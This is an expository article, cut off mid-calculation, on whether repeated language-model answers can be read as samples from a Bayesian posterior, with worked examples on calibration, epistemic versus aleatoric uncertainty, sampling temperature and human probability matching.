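# Repeated Language Model Answers as Posterior Samples: Measuring Uncertainty by Sampling

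## Samples, posteriors and measures of confidence

A large language model is a program that continues text, usually choosing each piece of the continuation partly at random, so asking it the same question several times may produce different answers. Researchers use this variation to measure uncertainty. The more the answers agree, the more confident they take the model to be. This practice draws on Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as degree of belief. On this view, the repeated answers are samples from a posterior, which is a probability distribution over something unknown, given the evidence.

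Suppose a user asks a small model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" seven times, "Lyon" twice and "Marseille" once. At the least, the 7 out of 10 estimates how often this model would answer "Paris" to this prompt over many runs. The estimate is rough, since a model that answers "Paris" exactly half the time would still do so seven or more times in about one in six batches of ten. A stronger interpretation treats 0.7 as the model's degree of belief that Paris is the capital. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer wants to know the chance that "Paris" is correct, which need not equal either the model's answer rate or its degree of belief.

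### From a prompt to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns the prompt's tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives a set of probabilities for the next token. A sampler draws one token from that set and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An answer is thus a chain of random draws, and its probability is a product, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out:

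p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

In an invented example for the capital question, each word is one token. The first token is "Paris" with probability 0.55, "It's" with 0.25, "Lyon" with 0.14 and "Marseille" with 0.06. After "It's", the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.60, "Lyon" with 0.24 and "Marseille" with 0.16. The string "It's Paris" therefore has probability 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so that answer has probability 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.20 for Lyon and 0.10 for Marseille. These three probabilities make up the model's answer distribution, which is the probability of each distinct answer after merging wordings with the same meaning, for fixed weights, prompt and sampling settings. The ten answers are independent samples from this distribution.

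All the randomness comes from sampling the tokens. Under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, the same model would answer "Paris" ten times out of ten, even though its probabilities would be unchanged. The spread of the answers therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, especially on temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities.

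### The coin and the posterior

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) contrasts two meanings of probability in statistics. For a frequentist, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it occurs as the number of trials grows without limit. For a Bayesian, it is a degree of belief, so probabilities can also describe a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the bias of a particular coin.

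Call that bias θ, the chance that the coin lands heads. Before any toss the Bayesian has a prior, p(θ). After seeing data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The factor p(D | θ), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the bias were θ, and p(D) scales the result so that it integrates to 1. Rasmussen (2016) applies the rule to a single coin toss in *Discrete Binary Distributions*. The prior is uniform, p(θ) = 1, so every bias from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible. The coin lands heads, so the likelihood is θ and the posterior is 2θ, which rises linearly from 0 at θ = 0 to 2 at θ = 1.

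To predict the next toss, the Bayesian averages over every bias the coin might have, weighting each by its posterior:

p(heads next | one head) = ∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3

The posterior predictive is the distribution of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. Maximum likelihood instead picks the single bias θ that makes the data most probable, so after one head it gives θ = 1 and predicts that every later toss will be heads. The prior also affects the prediction. Rasmussen's second learner, who starts out leaning towards a fair coin, predicts heads with probability 4/7.

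The posterior and the posterior predictive are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for language models. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, s heads in n tosses give a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads. This is 2/3 after one head in one toss and also after three heads in four tosses, although the posterior over the bias is narrower in the second case. Many independent simulations of the next toss would come up heads about two thirds of the time in either case, so they would not reveal which posterior was behind them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make the general point that samples of the next observation alone do not determine the posterior. Fresh samples from a language model are like those simulated tosses. At best they are draws from a posterior predictive, and they do not separate lack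 of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from randomness that more knowledge would not remove (aleatoric uncertainty).

### The posterior reading as a claim

Applied to repeated answers, with the correct answer as the unknown, the posterior reading makes three claims that need separate tests:

1. Frequencies equal degrees of belief. A model that answers "Paris" 70% of the time has a degree of belief of 0.7 in "Paris".
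2. Those beliefs are coherent. They obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.
3. Those beliefs track accuracy. Over many questions, answers with a belief of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

Testing whether frequencies equal beliefs requires a measure of belief other than the frequency itself. Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose one in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. They used 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number between 0 and 1 to each case, representing the model's degree of belief, and checked how well the number inferred from some responses predicted the rest. For highly capable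 models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. "Degree of belief" therefore has a usable meaning for strong models, at least in problems of this kind.

That falls well short of showing that answer frequencies equal the model's belief, and one of Smolin and Wilder's own results is evidence against it. The stronger the model, the closer its decisions came to a threshold rule, in which it almost always chose one action when the hidden number was above some level and the other when it was below. A threshold rule is sensible for deciding on a kidney test, but a model that treated factual questions the same way would answer "Paris" every time at a belief of 0.7, and its ten answers would make it look certain.

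Beliefs are coherent if they fit together, which can be checked in the coin example. A learner who has seen one head predicts heads with probability 2/3. Suppose the learner now makes up the next toss by sampling from this forecast. With probability 2/3 the made-up toss is a head and the predicted probability of heads on the following toss rises to 3/4; with probability 1/3 it is a tail and the prediction falls to 1/2. The average prediction is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. Made-up data contain no information about the coin, so they must not change the forecast on average. Falck and colleagues call this requirement the martingale property and give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 trial patients and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. If filling them in shifts the model's forecasts on average, the forecasts are incoherent, because the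 made-up results add no information about the drug.

A coherent learner, one that follows Bayes' rule at every step, can still be badly wrong. Suppose it starts out as sure that a coin is fair as if it had already seen 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails. If the coin is actually two-headed, then after twenty heads in a row the learner still puts the chance of another head at about 0.505. Whether a learner's beliefs track accuracy depends on the world as well as the learner, so checking it requires a set of questions with known answers.

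### Three sources of confidence

Sampling-based confidence is computed from repeated answers to the same question. The simplest version is the agreement score, the share of answers that fall in the most common answer class (0.7 for the capital question). Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, so it requires access to those probabilities but not repeated sampling. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when a user asks how sure it is.

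The three can disagree about one answer. In the invented example, the string "Paris" has probability 0.55 and the meaning "Paris" has 0.70, but the model could still write "95% sure" beside it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches badly, or the reverse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also distinguish uncertainty from confidence, which the literature often blurs. Uncertainty describes the whole distribution for a question and can be measured by entropy, while confidence describes a particular answer. In the example, the uncertainty is the same for both answers, but the confidence is 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Lyon".

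### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if answers with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Checking this takes many questions, because the answer to any one question is either right or wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) check it over whole datasets in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many responses to each question, use a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and take the fraction of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. Then they compare that confidence with how often the most common answer is correct.

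Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighting by the number of answers nₘ out of N:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

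Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and three ways of scoring them:

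| Confidence on right answers | Confidence on wrong answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1 |

The scores in the top row rank the answers perfectly but are far too high as probabilities, since mean confidence is 95% and accuracy is 50%. The constant score of 0.5 has no calibration error and a better Brier score than the top row, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the bins. Bins fine enough to separate 0.98 from 0.92 would raise the top row's error from 0.45 to 0.47.

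A good ranking is still useful, since anyone with enough labelled answers could learn that 0.98 means "right" and 0.92 means "wrong". But it is weak evidence for the posterior reading, which requires the numbers themselves to be correct. Much of the literature therefore offers only weak evidence on this question. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures.

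The word "right" is also ambiguous. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of one sampled response from the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct responses over unlimited samples. For the capital question, the expected accuracy is 0.7, so a confidence of 0.7 has a squared error of zero against it. Against single responses, which are each right or wrong, the same confidence has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, all of it due to the randomness of sampling. The choice of target matters in practice. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that at least one of 64 responses would solve a mathematics problem. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.154 using the correctness of one response and 0.0005 using the expected accuracy.

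Nakkiran and colleagues use another target, whether the most common answer is correct, and "Paris" scores 1 on it. When the most common answer is correct, its share of the samples equals the expected accuracy by definition, so we learn nothing from a match between the two on those questions. The informative test is to measure how often the most common answer is wrong among all the questions where its share is 0.7.

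Results also depend on the stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model has been trained further on example conversations (instruction tuning) and usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass a check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training tends to worsen calibration even while it raises accuracy. Chat products run on post-trained models, and their developers seldom publish calibration figures. The pair found no calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included one.

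## What a repeated sample is drawn from

Each of the ten answers to the capital question is a draw from the model's answer distribution. Whether it is also a draw from a posterior depends on what the posterior is about. Writers on language models use "posterior" for beliefs about three unknowns: the model's weights, the task the prompt poses, and the correct answer.

### Weights, task and answer

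The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Write θ for all of them together, as statisticians do for any unknown parameter. Given the training data D, a Bayesian would have a posterior p(θ | D) under which many settings of the weights remain plausible, and would average the predictions of all these settings to answer a prompt x:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dθ

Standard training produces a single setting of the weights, θ̂, and all ten runs use it. The answers are draws from p(y | x, θ̂), and none of them involves a draw from the weight posterior. Even if θ̂ is regarded as a draw from p(θ | D), all ten answers share that one draw, so they can't show the posterior's spread. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in a model's output to the input, the weights, the next-token probabilities and the decoding step that picks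 tokens. With one prompt and one model, only the decoding step adds randomness.

Uncertainty about the task, by contrast, can show up in fresh samples, meaning answers drawn independently from the same prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe how a model with fixed weights could act like a Bayesian while it processes a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", although the prompt never states that the task is to name nationalities. On their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and predicting the document well requires inferring that concept. The model's prediction then has this form:

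p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is a posterior predictive distribution in which the concept is the unknown and the prompt is the evidence. Each example in the prompt reweights the concepts by how probable they make it. If another concept makes each example a tenth as probable as the true concept does, three examples reduce its weight relative to the true concept to a thousandth of its initial value.

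Xie and colleagues prove that such a predictor becomes optimal as examples accumulate, but their proof relies on strong assumptions. The training text must be a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes in which an unseen state changes step by step and emits tokens), the language model must match the distribution of that text exactly, and the prompt's concept must be in the mixture and distinct enough from the other concepts. Small networks trained on such synthetic text did learn from examples in the prompt, but larger networks learned better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory about the text alone does not explain. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) still describes implicit inference as a prominent theory, and notes that the theory's posterior covers only tasks in the pre-training mixture.

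If the account is right, a sampled answer has the same distribution as one produced in two steps: draw a concept from p(concept | prompt), then draw an answer that fits it. A fresh sample would then reflect a posterior mainly about what kind of text the model is continuing. Suppose a fifth of the web pages that ask for the capital of France are collections of quiz-show blunders in which the contestant says "Lyon". A model that perfectly matched the distribution of answers across all pages asking the question would answer "Lyon" 20% of the time, and that 20% would reflect uncertainty about the kind of page rather than about the capital.

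The posterior over the correct answer is the probability that the capital is Paris given all the evidence. That probability would be close to 1, even though the model answers "Paris" at most 80% of the time.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ p log p, and in bits (logarithms to base 2) it is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 for a fair coin. When a Bayesian averages over weights, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts, as Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, set out:

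H[Y | x, D] = E_θ[ H[Y | x, θ] ] + I[Y ; θ | x, D]

The expected entropy, E_θ[H], is the entropy of the prediction under each setting of the weights, averaged over the settings. The mutual information, I, measures how much the predictions differ between settings. Researchers usually call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two equally probable settings give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The prediction under each setting has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are mutual information.

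With only one setting of the weights, there can be no disagreement between settings, so the mutual information is zero. The capital question's answer distribution (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has an entropy of 1.16 bits, and all of it counts as aleatoric, although nothing about the capital of France is random. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, accept this kind of consequence. They expect a model asked for the square root of 123456789 to show high aleatoric uncertainty, because its architecture may be unable to do the calculation however long it trains. A calculator would remove that uncertainty, so in the ordinary sense it is a lack of knowledge. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are accurate only to the extent that some setting of the weights captures everything there is to know.

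### Two coins that look the same

Fresh samples cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, even for a perfect predictor. Suppose one prompt asks for the result of tossing a fair coin, and another asks for the result of tossing a coin from an envelope, which is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric because no amount of study would reduce it, while the uncertainty about the envelope coin is epistemic because one toss reveals the result of all the others. A perfect predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, so fresh samples of the first toss have the same distribution for either prompt, with about 500 heads in 1,000 samples.

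The difference appears under predictive resampling, in which each draw depends on the earlier ones. The predictor simulates a first toss of a coin and then simulates the next toss of the same coin with the first toss added to the prompt.

| | Fair coin | Envelope coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on the second toss, after a head | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heads on the second toss, after a tail | 1/2 | 0 |
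| Two tosses that differ | 1/2 | 0 |

The forecast for the envelope coin jumps to 1 or 0 after the first toss, but the average of the two is still 1/2, as the martingale property requires. Falck and colleagues explain how longer sequences recover the full posterior over the coin's bias. The predictor continues a sequence until the share of heads settles, then starts a new one. If the predictor is coherent, the settled shares are draws from the posterior. They are all close to 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the envelope coin half are 1 and half are 0.

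*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time with a coin that has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3. Both have a 1/3 chance of landing tails on one toss, but the gap between their chances of landing all tails grows with the number of tosses. The chance of five tails in a row is 1/243 for the first coin and still 1/3 for the second.

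Two draws are already enough to measure the epistemic part, and Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as labels from two people, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. A model that has already learned the true distribution of answers gains nothing by peeking. Their measure compares the probability of an answer y before and after the model sees someone else give it:

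V(y) = p(y) · [ p(y | another answer was y) − p(y) ]

For the fair coin, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the envelope coin, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the variance of a bias that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Johnson and colleagues prove that V gives the correct variance whenever the model is calibrated on pairs.

Ordinary language models have had no such training. A second answer may repeat the first because text is often repetitive, or differ because repeating the question suggests that the first answer was wrong. Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in models up to GPT-4, so a forecast that changes once the model has seen an earlier answer is not, by itself, evidence of missing knowledge.

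### When the answer distribution is enough

Many decisions don't require the distinction. Someone who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 2 by acting on a wrong one should act on "Paris" if it has a 0.7 chance of being right, because the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. The reason for the remaining 0.3 doesn't affect this result. An even-money bet on the next toss is likewise worth the same for the fair coin and the envelope coin. If a question has one right answer and the answer distribution is calibrated, a one-off decision of this kind needs only the probabilities in that distribution.

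*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives this defence of sampling a mathematical basis. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true distribution of answers and the model's. When only one answer is right, the divergence reduces to −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large mismatch, because a spread-out distribution can't have nearly all its probability on any one answer. With three candidate cities and an entropy of 1.16 bits, no city can have a probability above about 0.71, so the mismatch is at least 0.49 bits whichever city is the capital. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small mismatch, since the model may be confidently wrong, but a model with low average loss can't be confidently wrong often.

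Their experiments are consistent with this. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that each have one answer, they computed semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning. Semantic entropy correctly ranked pairs of questions by epistemic uncertainty 73 to 91% of the time across six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Decisions that involve more than one outcome are harder. Seeing one toss before betting turns an even bet into a certain win with the envelope coin but does not help with the fair coin. For a language model, looking something up is like seeing that toss, and the answer frequencies alone do not show whether it would help.

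Choosing several things at once raises the same problem. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. Two of the films each have a 0.62 chance of pleasing the user, and the other two each have a 0.5 chance. If the service recommends the two 0.62 films, there is a more than 10% chance that the user enjoys neither. The 0.5 films are the better pair because each is almost certain to please a different type of user, so the user nearly always enjoys one of them.

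### Several right answers and unclear questions

The defence of sampling also fails when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues include a question that asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, to which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. A model that divides its answers evenly among the three has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, but this entropy may not reflect any lack of knowledge. The model's distribution cannot show whether it does, because the true distribution of answers might match it exactly or might lie entirely on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability.

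To test the effect, they collected 468 questions of this kind and a further 2,553 ambiguous ones, and estimated the true answer distributions by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. Guessing would rank pairs correctly 50% of the time, and semantic entropy did so only 52 to 59% of the time on the smaller set and 57 to 67% on the larger.

The mathematical argument is more convincing than the size of that drop, because Wikipedia counts are a questionable standard for what a model should answer. A model that always outputs "oxygen" is right every time, so a user who only wants a correct answer would have no reason to distrust it. Yet its mismatch with the counts is infinite because it never outputs "heat" or "fuel".

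Ambiguous wording causes a related problem. "When did the series The Office end?" has one answer for the British series and another for the American. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that sampled answers can hide ambiguity or falsely suggest it. A model that has learned only one of the dates may give it for both series, so its answers agree even though the question is ambiguous. A model may also respond differently to two rewordings of a clear question, which makes the question look ambiguous.

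Their alternative has a model list the possible readings of a question without answering them, then measures how widely the readings vary. Across three benchmarks it picked out ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for methods based on answers. Both scores are poor, and the more impressive gain is that the new method needs 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Telling ambiguity from missing knowledge is still worth pursuing, because a model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question but search for knowledge it lacks. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a separate ambiguity signal also helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, since those scores mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

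### Varying the weights

Sampling from the weight posterior requires changing the weights, and existing methods only approximate it. The most direct method is to train an ensemble of several copies of a model and treat each copy as a draw. Fully training several copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so Balabanov and Linander used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pre-trained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices. They trained five sets of corrections for Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Each set had about 3.4 million adjustable numbers, and a prior centred on the pre-trained weights kept the corrections small. They averaged the five models' predictions on multiple-choice questions.

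On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, averaging the five models substantially reduced the overfitting that set in as fine-tuning continued, because the models became confident in different answers. But on science and social-science questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, five models did no better than one, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets. The five models also share their pre-trained weights, so their disagreement mostly reflects uncertainty from fine-tuning and captures little of the uncertainty from pre-training.

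The Laplace approximation starts from one trained model and fits a bell curve around its weights. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change would make the model fit the training data much worse, and wide where a change would hardly matter. Sampling from it gives models close to the original, but not very different weights that fit the data equally well. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each run.

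Ou and colleagues rate the computational demands of LoRA ensembles and of Laplace approximations for LoRA as high, since both require fine-tuning. Some newer methods work on a model that is already trained and need a medium amount of compute, comparable to semantic entropy. Both the LoRA methods and these newer ones need access to the weights, so people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use them.

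Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, avoid drawing weights altogether. They compute how steeply the probability of an output changes as each weight changes, and use the squared length of that gradient as the epistemic uncertainty:

Var_θ[ p(y | x, θ) ] ≈ ‖∇_θ p(y | x, θ̂)‖²

One measure of epistemic uncertainty is how much a small change to the weights would change an output's probability. It is a crude approximation because it treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others. Grünefeld and colleagues used this and other measures to predict whether the final answer would be right on mathematics and logic problems, with five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The epistemic measure did slightly worse than two measures computed from the token probabilities at fixed weights, which reached an AUROC of 0.78.

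Disagreement between models also has limits as a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information of M equally weighted models cannot exceed log M, or 2.32 bits for five models, and Aldomà and colleagues point out that models that are all confidently wrong may not disagree at all. Disagreement is also less reliable when questions have several right answers. When Tomov and colleagues treated three different language models as an ensemble, the models' mutual information ranked pairs correctly 85 to 87% of the time on TriviaQA but only about 50% of the time on the 468 questions with several right answers.

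### Temperature and truncation

Fresh samples come from p(y | x, θ̂) only if the sampler uses the next-token probabilities unchanged, which means a temperature of 1 and no truncation. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T = 0.5 squares the token probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for two tokens become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. Changing the temperature adds no evidence, so the original and rescaled pairs can't both be the model's posterior.

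Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold p, then discards the others and rescales. Applying these settings at each token of the capital example gives the following answer distributions, rounded to two places:

| Sampling setting | Paris | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
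| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Top-p 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |

The zero for Marseille is especially hard to interpret as a belief. Under Bayes' rule, an answer with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives, so a Bayesian assigns 0 only to answers they consider impossible. Top-p sampling assigns 0 to any answer that is unlikely enough.

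Temperature acts on tokens, not meanings, so it can change which answer is most likely. Suppose four opening words, each with probability 0.15, all lead to "Paris", and a fifth, with probability 0.40, leads to "Lyon". At temperature 1, Paris leads by 0.60 to 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares each word's probability before normalizing, which gives totals of 0.09 for Paris and 0.16 for Lyon, so Lyon leads by 0.64 to 0.36. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely opening word, so it would answer "Lyon" every time.

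Temperature 1 is the best-justified setting for a base model, because pre-training penalizes any departure from the frequencies in the text. The justification is weaker for a post-trained model, because reinforcement learning usually rewards good answers rather than accurate frequencies. A researcher can instead choose the temperature at which agreement among the samples best matches accuracy on questions with known answers. The resulting confidence score may be useful, but its calibration comes from fitting the temperature, so it is not evidence that the model's own samples were draws from a posterior.

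## Probability matching in people and language models

Probability matching means choosing each answer as often as one believes it to be right. Someone who thinks one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance would choose the first 70 times in 100 and the second 30 times. Maximizing means choosing the likelier answer every time. Repeated answers show how confident someone is only if they match, because a maximizer looks certain at any level of confidence. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people match or maximize.

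### Samples from a human posterior

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people often match probabilities because they base each answer on one or a few samples from a posterior. In one experiment, people studied examples from two categories, A and B, and then sorted new items. A Bayesian model of this task averages the predictions of every logical rule that could separate the categories, weighted by each rule's posterior probability. The share of participants who put an item in category A was almost exactly the model's probability for A.

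The averaging model, however, poorly fitted how each of more than 100 people sorted seven test items. Each person seemed to pick one or a few rules and apply them throughout, with likelier rules picked more often, so that the posterior appeared only in the group's combined answers.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, found a similar pattern in guesses about ordinary life. They asked people to guess the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. The median guess was close to the median of a posterior based on real baking times, and the same held for film takings, life spans and other quantities. Vul and colleagues show that the guesses were spread out much as the posterior was, although they were too tightly bunched for life spans. If everyone had worked out the posterior median and then made a small error, the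 guesses would have clustered around it.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a reply also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, objected that a group can match a distribution that none of its members knows. They simulated people who remember two examples each, such as a 5-line poem and a 12-line poem. Each simulated person answers with the smallest remembered value at least as large as the figure in the question, or adds 30% to that figure if neither example is large enough. The simulated groups' answers came closer to the human medians than the Bayesian model's did in six of eight domains. Mozer and colleagues would accept a model with twenty samples per person as a version of the Bayesian theory, but they consider a model with two samples a different theory.

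The disagreement matters for repeated questions because a person who relies on the same two remembered poems gives the same answer every time, so we learn nothing more about the distribution of poem lengths by asking again.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested the two accounts by questioning 35 people repeatedly, using each answer to set a later question. For example, if someone predicted that a film would earn $80 million, a later question gave a random amount below $80 million as the film's earnings so far. In theory, people who sample from their posterior will drift towards answers distributed like their prior, whatever the first question, while people with two fixed memories will soon repeat a single number. The pooled answers were much closer to the sampling account, with an average deviation of 11.1 against 30.1 for the two-memory account,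 though the two-memory account did slightly better for poems and life spans.

Even so, one person's answers may vary too little. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of an item, such as a diamond ring, several times, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while the spread across people was closer to that of real prices. They suspect that people reuse earlier samples, but acknowledge that fixed personal biases could produce the same pattern. A language model's fresh samples are independent, so reuse cannot explain a narrow spread in them.

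### When one sample is enough

Matching looks like a mistake, because it gives up accuracy. Let p be the probability that the likelier answer is right, and q the probability of choosing it. Then:

chance of being right = q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

With p = 0.7, someone who follows a single sample chooses the likelier answer with probability q = 0.7 and is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Someone who follows the majority of three samples has q = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

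| Strategy | Chance of choosing the likelier answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Majority of three | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Maximizing | 1 | 0.70 |

Vul and colleagues argue that taking a few samples can still be the best policy if each one takes time. Suppose acting on a decision takes ten seconds and drawing a sample takes one. In an hour, someone who guesses blindly makes 360 decisions and gets 180 right. With one sample per decision, they make 327 decisions and get about 190 right. With three samples, they make 277 decisions and get about 170 right, so one sample is best.

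The result depends on the penalty for wrong answers and on how long acting takes relative to sampling. If each wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, five samples per decision give the highest net gain in this example. But the example uses p = 0.7, which is close to the value at which extra samples help most. Vul and colleagues average over all values of p from 0.5 to 1 and find that one sample is still the best choice under that penalty if acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

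If the argument is right, people should come closer to maximizing when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, the gain available from maximizing correlated at 0.61 with the number of samples people seemed to use. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the correlation is only suggestive. Vul and colleagues also limit their claim to choices and guesses. When asked how likely something is, people seem to use many samples or the whole posterior.

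A language model saves no time by sampling a short answer, because picking the most likely token takes about as long as sampling one. If a model's answers match its uncertainty, the reason is probably its training.

### What training rewards

Pre-training scores a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "yes" follows a certain context 70% of the time in the training text and "no" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is:

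L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.88 bits. The loss rises to 1.10 bits at q = 0.9 and is infinite at q = 1, because a model that rules out "no" incurs infinite loss when "no" appears. For any number of answers, the average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution to it, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Log loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is right.

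Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a hundred questions that the model cannot tell apart, with "yes" the right answer to 70 of them. The expected reward per question is:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

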